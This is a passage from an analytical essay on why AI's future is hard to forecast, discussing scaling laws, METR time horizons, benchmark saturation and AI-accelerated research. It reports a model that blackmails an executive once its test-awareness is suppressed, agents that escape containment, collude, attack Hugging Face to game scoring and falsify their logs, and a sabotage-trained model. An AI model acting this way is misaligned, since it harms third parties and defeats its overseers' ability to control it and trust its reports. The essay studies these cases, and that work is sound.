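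The two problems overlap. A good explanation supports counterfactuals, which are claims about how the output would have differed if the input had been different, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists the difficulty of obtaining them among the problems that opacity causes. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too low. From this explanation, we can also predict how the software would treat the same applicant on a higher salary. But the explanation covers only the elements of the software that mattered in this case, so it doesn't help with an unusual application that involves other elements. Predicting the software's behaviour in general would require knowing which elements matter for every input, including inputs nobody has thought of. A system that engineers have not yet trained has no internal elements to explain.

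### The argument from opacity

The argument that opacity makes the AI trajectory deeply uncertain has three premises.

1. Training produces a learned system's behaviour, and nobody specifies that behaviour in advance.
2. No accepted theory derives a system's abilities from its training inputs, such as its size, its data and the computing power used.
3. Tests cover only some of the contexts in which people will use the system.

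Therefore nobody can reliably derive the next system's abilities and failures in advance.

The premise about learning is true but easy to overstate. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the training procedure is not mysterious, and that students often write one in their first course on the subject. Only the finished network is too large to survey. Developers also steer the result by choosing examples and rewarding the answers they want, though they still have no written specification against which to check the program. But learned behaviour can be predictable. Guide dogs learn their behaviour, and their trainers predict it well enough for blind people to rely on it. So the argument depends on the premises about theory and tests.

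### What scaling laws predict

The nearest thing to a theory is the scaling law. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this: for each token, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then average over a large amount of text. As engineers spend more computing power *C* on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

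*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power they used, since text is never perfectly predictable, and *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. The curve follows from a more detailed formula, in which *p* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *d* the number of tokens in the training data:

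*L*(*p*, *d*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*p*^*α* + *B*/*d*^*β*

Computing power is proportional to *p* × *d*. If engineers always divide their budget between size and data in the best way, the two fractions shrink in proportion, and *b* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.3, *b* is 0.15, and each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the gap between the loss and *L*∞.

Researchers have found curves of this kind over many orders of magnitude, but the details are easy to get wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recall in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the two most influential studies contradicted each other. The 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained early language models on too little text. The 2022 study found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. In their own experiments, on models of 4 to 268 million parameters,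 Lourie and colleagues saw no law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256. They add that small errors compound when someone extends the curve a long way. Even so, a large model's loss is probably one of the more predictable quantities in AI.

Because a model's loss is an average over every kind of text, it doesn't show which abilities the model has. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a new model does sums perfectly where the previous one could not do them, so the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0. The average loss falls by 0.0003, and very slightly better predictions of commas could produce the same fall. A forecaster who knew next year's loss to three decimal places therefore could not tell whether the new model would be able to add.

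Lourie and colleagues use a looser link between loss and ability in their own work. Models that reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ, provided they were trained on the same data. A researcher can therefore compare two designs with few resources. But nobody can use this link to tell which abilities will come with a loss that no model has yet reached, and developers change their training data from one generation of models to the next.

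### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance after it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. One example was a test of modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. Small models seemed incapable of it, and accuracy began to climb suddenly once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In a case like this, researchers cannot predict the improvement from the scores of earlier models.

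Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of the scoring. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is right in every detail. If an answer is 50 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is *q*⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
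| --- | --- |
| 0.90 | about 0.5% |
| 0.95 | about 8% |
| 0.98 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | about 60% |

When a test gives no partial credit, steady progress on single tokens appears as a sudden jump in the score. When researchers switched to measures that do give partial credit, such as the probability of each correct token, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

The objection explains many of the jumps, but they still matter to users, since a pharmacist, for example, can't use a prescription that is 95 per cent right. The smooth measure is also less reliable for forecasting than it looks. A forecaster who expects a per-token accuracy of 0.98 and gets 0.99 is wrong by one percentage point about tokens but by 24 about whole answers. Forecasters also have to know which task to track.

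Some jumps in ability remain when the measure changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of various sizes on addition, hundreds of times. Runs at each size differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. The models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even though the result of a typical run jumped.

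Zhao and colleagues found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers in 80 different random ways and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required form, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model three times as large reached roughly that level or better every time, so random variation may matter less for models well above the minimum size for a skill. The researchers used small or partly reset models because repeating a large training run is too expensive.

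With small models, researchers can repeat a training run and measure how often it produces an ability, so the chance of that ability appearing is a risk in Knight's sense. The developer of the largest model usually makes only one full-scale run and cannot observe a frequency. Some abilities also appear without any change in scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A law that relates ability to training would not have predicted this improvement, because it came from how people used the models.

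### Predicting performance on particular tasks

Average performance over many tasks has been easier to predict than performance on single tasks. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted average task performance from loss, but left individual tasks to later research. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined that study's 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to use. The patterns also varied between experiments. On a test of common-sense questions, performance went up and down in one group's experiments and followed a clean law in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same body of text.

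Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give the best evidence on the other side. Their team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and skipped the loss altogether. They related accuracy *Q* on each task directly to computing power:

−log *Q* = *k*/*C*^*m*

where *k* and *m* are constants for the task. On multiple-choice tests they first adjusted *Q* for guessing. They fitted the constants on cheaper runs and used them to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Over twelve well-known tests the average error was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. They also cite an OpenAI forecast of GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems, extrapolated from models that had used a thousandth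 of the computing power.

These results make it hard to claim that abilities are simply unpredictable. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Excluding lower scores is statistically sound because they are noisy, but it also removes the part of the curve before an ability appears. The law can therefore predict how fast a visible ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear. Its formula also assumes that accuracy approaches 100 per cent as computing power grows, which rules out the declines that Lourie, Hu and Cho found. Developers' computing power would also grow 6.7-fold in about 17 months, given Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors for cheaper hardware and higher spending (1.5 × 2.5).

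Both groups can be right, because Apple's researchers kept the recipe fixed and chose popular tests, while Lourie, Hu and Cho pooled data from other people's experiments. The latter acknowledge that better technique may overcome the difficulties they found. Training on the test tasks themselves can also make performance look more predictable, according to work cited in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

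*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the histories of other models to predict a model's accuracy, instead of using a simple formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard curve, and it also worked on tasks outside its training data. Someone could therefore forecast quite well without an accepted theory, as doctors could predict aspirin's effects before anyone knew how it worked. But the method requires data on the model's accuracy so far and a test that someone has already written.

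So the premise about theory is true, but it supports only part of the conclusion. A developer can often predict roughly how the next model will do on an established test, at least if the training recipe stays much the same. Nobody has a comparable way to predict abilities that no current model shows or that nobody has thought to test. The uncertainty about these abilities is possibilistic, and a more accurate scaling law would not remove it.

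### Tests that a model recognises

Tests cover only some contexts, but so do medical trials. *Grounds for trust* (2019) considers whether people can gain knowledge from opaque computer simulations. The reliabilist answer is that they can, if the process has a good enough track record. A hospital can rely on a fixed X-ray classifier for this reason. But the reasoning requires performance in use to resemble performance in tests, and a new model has little track record of its own.

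Language models threaten that resemblance because they can detect signs that a situation is a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a staged scenario, the model was working as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Earlier models had sometimes done so, but this one never did. Yet before it wrote anything, its internal activity contained patterns linked to "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with testing, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

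A tester who saw only the model's answers would have recorded a blackmail rate of zero. That figure describes conduct in situations that look staged, and nobody knows how far it applies to real ones. The scenario was contrived, so the model might have found a more realistic one harder to recognise as a test, and suppressing internal patterns could have side effects unrelated to testing. Anthropic concludes only that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model's recognition of the test. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers had written that rule and investigators could look for it, but nobody wrote a corresponding rule for the language model.

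### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model takes many steps on its own towards a goal. During the tests, agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research investigate the events of 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

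OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the interest in Hugging Face came mostly from trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and less from trying to steal answers. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale.

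Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) five things that she had got badly wrong before she saw the evidence:

- the number of agents involved;
- how much they communicated;
- what they were trying to achieve;
- their readiness to risk failing their own tasks to help the others;
- their efforts to manipulate the records.

Cotra studies such risks for a living, and she was guessing about a past event that the press had already partly reported. Her surprise is good evidence that the usual lists of what might go wrong did not include this conduct.

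The failure seems to have been only partly foreseeable. Researchers already knew that models sometimes cheat on tests. One reader of Cotra's post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. On that view, the kind of failure was predictable and only its form and scale were new. But Cotra says that the typical published case six months earlier involved a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer, and testing agents one at a time would not have revealed how a thousand of them would behave together. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, but one of them set up the main message board and hundreds of others found it. An average failure rate per agent would have been a poor guide to the outcome, because so much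 depended on how the agents interacted.

Model size did not help much in predicting this behavior either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models in the tests. Scaling laws describe how well a model performs, but the surprise in July was what the models tried to do.

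The incident happened during a test with some safeguards deliberately reduced, so it is weaker evidence about products on sale. OpenAI could also have prevented the harm without predicting it. Another reader asked why the company had not used machines with no connection to the internet or to each other, which would have worked whatever the agents tried.

The events were hard to explain even afterwards. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They could describe what the agents under investigation did and the reasons those agents wrote down, but could not identify which features of training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would have to rerun the models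 in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, it would also retrain the models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

### How far interpretability reaches

Interpretability researchers try to make networks less opaque by working out what the numbers inside them represent. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, set out the method behind the blackmail experiment. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The method estimates how a small change in *h* at a given layer would alter the state at the final layer, from which the model produces its words:

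*J* = the average of ∂*h*(final layer)/∂*h*(given layer)

The average covers a thousand prompts and later positions in the text, which removes effects specific to one prompt. When researchers apply *J* to the model's state at some moment and convert the result into vocabulary, they get a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later, even if it never does.

The model uses the words on its internal list in its reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared on the list although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

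Methods like this can sometimes help predict a model's behavior as well as explain it. The researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write sabotaged code. When it answered ordinary requests, its output looked normal, but the internal list at the start of its reply contained words such as "fraud" and "secretly". An inspector could have found this warning before the model did any damage. However, the researchers already knew that something was wrong with the model, and searching for an unknown fault would be harder.

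Gurnee and colleagues do not think that monitoring these patterns is enough to rule out dangerous plans. The method picks up only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the people reading them. The patterns also account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Well-practised behaviour can bypass them, so a bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might never show up. The researchers also cannot predict which computations will use the patterns. The model remains opaque by Humphreys' definition, though less so than before July 2026.

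The method also works only on a finished model. A developer can use it between training and release, when even a partial warning is valuable because the developer can still hold the model back. But governments planning for systems that companies will train in 2029 have no model to examine. Findings from today's models may not apply to those systems, because the researchers don't know how the structure they found changes with a model's size.

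## The pace of development

The faster AI changes, the less we can learn about the models of 2029 by studying today's. Many writers think it is changing too fast for anyone to foresee where it is going. They usually argue that progress is fast, that its rate is changing, and that institutions learn more slowly than the technology advances.

Speed alone doesn't make anything unpredictable. Halley's comet passes the sun at more than 50 kilometres a second, and astronomers know it will return in 2061. Chip makers could plan around Moore's law because transistor counts grew regularly as well as quickly. Fast progress in AI would be just as manageable if it followed a known curve, people could keep measuring it, and they knew what each point on the curve would lead to.

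### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of the pace of AI development is the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other researchers at METR, proposed the measure because scores on ordinary tests reveal little about real work. The procedure, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps.

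1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
3. It runs the AI system six times on each task and checks the results for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

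P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

Here *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

A horizon of two hours refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the system usually finishes such a task several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

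Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the doubling time as 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024.

Some of the acceleration in these figures is probably real, but part of it comes from the change of tasks, because the two shorter doubling times were 165 and 109 days on the old set. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR (2026) also reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less. The mistake had therefore slightly exaggerated the speed-up, though at a doubling time of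 89 days, 20 per cent is only about a month's progress.

### How much depends on the doubling time

Small differences between doubling times matter a great deal over a few years, because the doubling time sits in an exponent. If the horizon today is *h*₀ and it doubles every *d* days, then after *T* days it is

*h*(*T*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*)

METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Extending the three trends two years from that estimate gives very different horizons.

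| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 158 hours | 4 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 575 hours | 14 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 3,600 hours | 90 |

The calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice of trend and is not a forecast. All three trends come from the same organisation, the same method and largely the same models, yet the highest result is 23 times the lowest. A manager could fit a four-week task into an existing project plan, but a 90-week task is often the whole project.

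The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. After two years, the low end combined with the slowest trend gives 66 hours, and the high end with the fastest gives about 20,000. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. Writing for METR (2026), one of the metric's main developers had already complained in January that many people overstate its precision.

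Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Locating *h* on the curve requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models were failing very few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. With so little evidence at the top of the range, results on a handful of tasks can move the estimate by many hours.

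METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November, and its full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand press account, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 110 days.

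This result is a rough check on the three trends. Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 25, 37 or 62 hours, depending on the trend. A 40-hour week fits the middle trend best, but 40 hours was already inside the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison cannot rule out the other two.

### A steadier index

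Progress looks steadier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where the rate rose once, around April 2024, and has changed little since. The index combines scores from many tests, using models that have taken several of them to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty. Harder tests can then replace those the best models have mastered. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. Epoch's later data, which run to September 2026, show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

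The index and the time horizon roughly agree. From GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, the index rose by about 17 points and the horizon grew tenfold, from 4 minutes to 40. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose by 17 points again and the horizon grew about thirteenfold, from three hours to a working week. If 17 points correspond to a tenfold increase or a little more, a rise of 14 or 15 points a year means the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Judging by these rough numbers, public models seem to have been improving fast and fairly regularly for two years.

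However, predicting the index is not enough to predict AI's effects, because the index's points have no meaning outside it and nobody knows what score a given effect requires. A forecaster who had known Astra's score in advance could not have worked out from it whether law firms would stop hiring juniors, or whether hundreds of agents would cooperate in attacking another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

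The same kind of measurement can also produce very different results in tests and in actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure the 50 per cent horizon in October was only two or three hours, compared with about a week in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do, because their designers choose tasks that a program can mark and leave out the messiness of ordinary work. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts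 would predict.

Naam is right about the level, but the case for slow growth is weaker. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. So on OpenAI's own work, the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is within the range of METR's trends. As the agents improved, staff may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. A firm deciding whether to dismiss its programmers should still use the workplace figures, which are much lower.

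### Tests that run out

Tracking AI progress over time requires tests that stay useful, but AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) keep becoming saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release.

A test reveals less about gains in ability as scores approach 100 per cent. If a model's score follows an S-shaped curve like METR's, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50 to 73 per cent would raise a score of 98 per cent to only 99.3. On a test with 43 problems, each worth 2.3 points, nobody could detect that 1.3-point rise because it is smaller than the value of one problem.

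FrontierMath Tier 4, which now has 43 problems, is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems that Epoch maintains. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl listed a rise from 10 to 25 per cent on the full collection among that year's striking results. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two Tier 4 scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between after finding errors in 42 per cent of the full collection.

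ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, went unbeaten for only about six months. People can solve all of its environments, but the best AI score in March was 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. A trend line would depend on which of these scores is used, since only the first leaves much room for improvement.

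When AI models saturate a test, researchers write a harder one, and the old scores can't be continued on the new scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the models of 2035, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. METR designed the time horizon to solve this problem by rating easy and hard tasks on a single scale, based on how long they take humans. But somebody still has to supply the hard tasks, and within weeks of introducing an enlarged set, METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

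Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. Timing five people on a 575-hour task would take more than a year of paid work, and the best models might have mastered the task before METR finished. Epoch's index also depends on new tests. Fast progress therefore makes the measurements less reliable at the top of the range, where forecasters need them most, even if that progress is perfectly regular.

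### AI that speeds up AI research

The rate of progress might also change because AI systems help to build their successors. Genewein and colleagues describe the loop: AI speeds up AI research, the research produces faster and better systems, and developers use those systems to speed up research again. In ordinary exponential growth the growth rate is constant. With a strong enough loop it would rise along with ability, and growth would be hyperbolic. If *A* stands for ability, starting at 1, and *g* for the initial growth rate:

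- exponential growth: d*A*/d*t* = *gA*, so *A* = e^(*gt*);
- hyperbolic growth: d*A*/d*t* = *gA*², so *A* = 1/(1 − *gt*).

With *g* at 0.5 a year, the two curves look almost the same at first.

| Months | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 18 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 21 | 2.40 | 8.00 |
| 24 | 2.72 | no finite value |

No real quantity can become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other frictions to slow growth long before that point, but they say nobody knows when these frictions would take effect. With measurements as noisy as METR's, nobody could tell the two curves apart in the first few months, when the information would be most useful.

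Frictions matter because research includes steps that AI may not speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If AI makes half of the work on a project 12 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. If the share rises to nine-tenths, the project goes 5.7 times faster. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the work AI cannot yet speed up, and how long that will last.

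The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal test scores, data on computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

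In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

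METR's own estimate also depends heavily on method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The tests cover tasks with clear answers, and METR concedes that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look steeper. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

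Anthropic had reached a more cautious conclusion in August. Its safety policy draws a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its risk report that it did not think its models had reached that line. METR thought the public version of this report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

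The two assessments are closer than they appear. METR included newer models, and if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone makes research about 1.7 times faster, which is less than double. One year of faster growth can't show that the faster rate will last. The evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish a sustained doubling, let alone a growth rate that keeps rising.

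The steady Epoch index is weak evidence against METR's finding because it covers only models that companies have released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that one can argue from public models alone that the rate has not changed, apart from one jump, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If companies hold back their best systems for longer, the public trend could stay steady while progress inside the companies speeds up.

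He writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. Naam, writing the same month, thinks the workplace data rule out such a sudden change. Each plausibly explains why the other's numbers are misleading, and they disagree about whether some part of research will resist automation. The best current evidence for such a bottleneck concerns judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress within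 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion.

Automated research could make both the speed and the direction of progress harder to predict. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that cheaper experiments will encourage researchers to explore new designs instead of refining known ones. If so, scaling laws would be less useful, because they work best when developers keep to the same recipe.

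### Institutions that learn more slowly

Legislators, courts and regulators work at a pace that has little to do with AI, so rules lag behind the technology, which is known as the pacing problem. If a law were drafted with 12-hour tasks in mind and took two years to pass, it would come into force when systems could complete tasks of 158 to 3,600 hours, depending on which of METR's three trends holds.

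The pacing problem is not in itself evidence of deep uncertainty, because a slow institution can fall behind even when everyone knows what is coming. Governments knew decades ahead that their populations would age, and many still reformed pensions late.

The Collingridge dilemma involves ignorance as well as delay. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Around 1900, cities could have limited cars easily, but few people imagined suburbs where residents would need one. By 1960 the effects were obvious, but millions of people lived in those suburbs and depended on cars.

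AI fits the dilemma only in part. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, which is impossible with a motorway. But it can't recall a model that others have downloaded, and a firm that has dismissed its translators can't quickly get them back. Both kinds of dependence can build up before anyone has studied the effects.

Speed makes the dilemma worse because evidence goes out of date. Suppose an education ministry runs a three-year trial of an AI tutor. Even if the trial is excellent, by the time the results arrive, schools will be using a tutor built on a model several generations newer than the one tested. Rapid change can therefore turn a factual question that data should be able to answer into one that research can't answer in time for the decision.

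AI specialists also struggle to keep up. Bengio and colleagues published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and issued an update later that year because annual reports were too infrequent to keep pace with new developments. By the time METR published its review of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, the company had already trained at least two newer ones. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and after its update of 8 May 2026 it still had no figures for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

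Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking many indicators in real time instead of waiting for annual assessments. Better monitoring would help measure capabilities, since most of the delay there comes from shortages of staff and test material that money can reduce. It would help less with social effects, because however often researchers test the models, they will have to wait years to learn how people who started work in 2026 fared.

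## Systems that combine more information than people can survey

Even if AI development stopped tomorrow and researchers had unlimited time to study existing models, none of them could read everything those models learned from. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly 0.75 English words per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 257,000 years to read them, nearly as long as our species has existed.

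### The argument from volume

People who think that sheer volume of information makes the AI trajectory deeply uncertain reason roughly as follows.

1. AI systems draw conclusions from more information than any person or team can review.
2. People who cannot review the information cannot anticipate what a system will conclude from it.
3. Nor can they fully check the conclusion once they have it.

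Therefore, as such systems make more discoveries and decisions, people can neither foresee nor verify much of what will shape the future.

This argument would hold even if engineers understood every number inside a network, so it differs from the argument from opacity. A tax office's program for adding up 30 million returns is completely transparent, yet no official can state the total before the program runs or redo the sum by hand.

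Officials can still audit such a program by checking a random sample of returns, since a mistake in one return barely changes the total. Sampling works much less well on a chain of reasoning, where a single bad step can ruin the conclusion. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a reader who checks 500 at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

The figure of 257,000 years overstates the problem, though, because hardly any conclusion depends on all 15 trillion tokens. A pharmacist might need only three papers to check a model's warning about two medicines. How hard a conclusion is to check depends on how much information it relies on and whether anyone can find that information.

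### Breadth, synthesis and pooling

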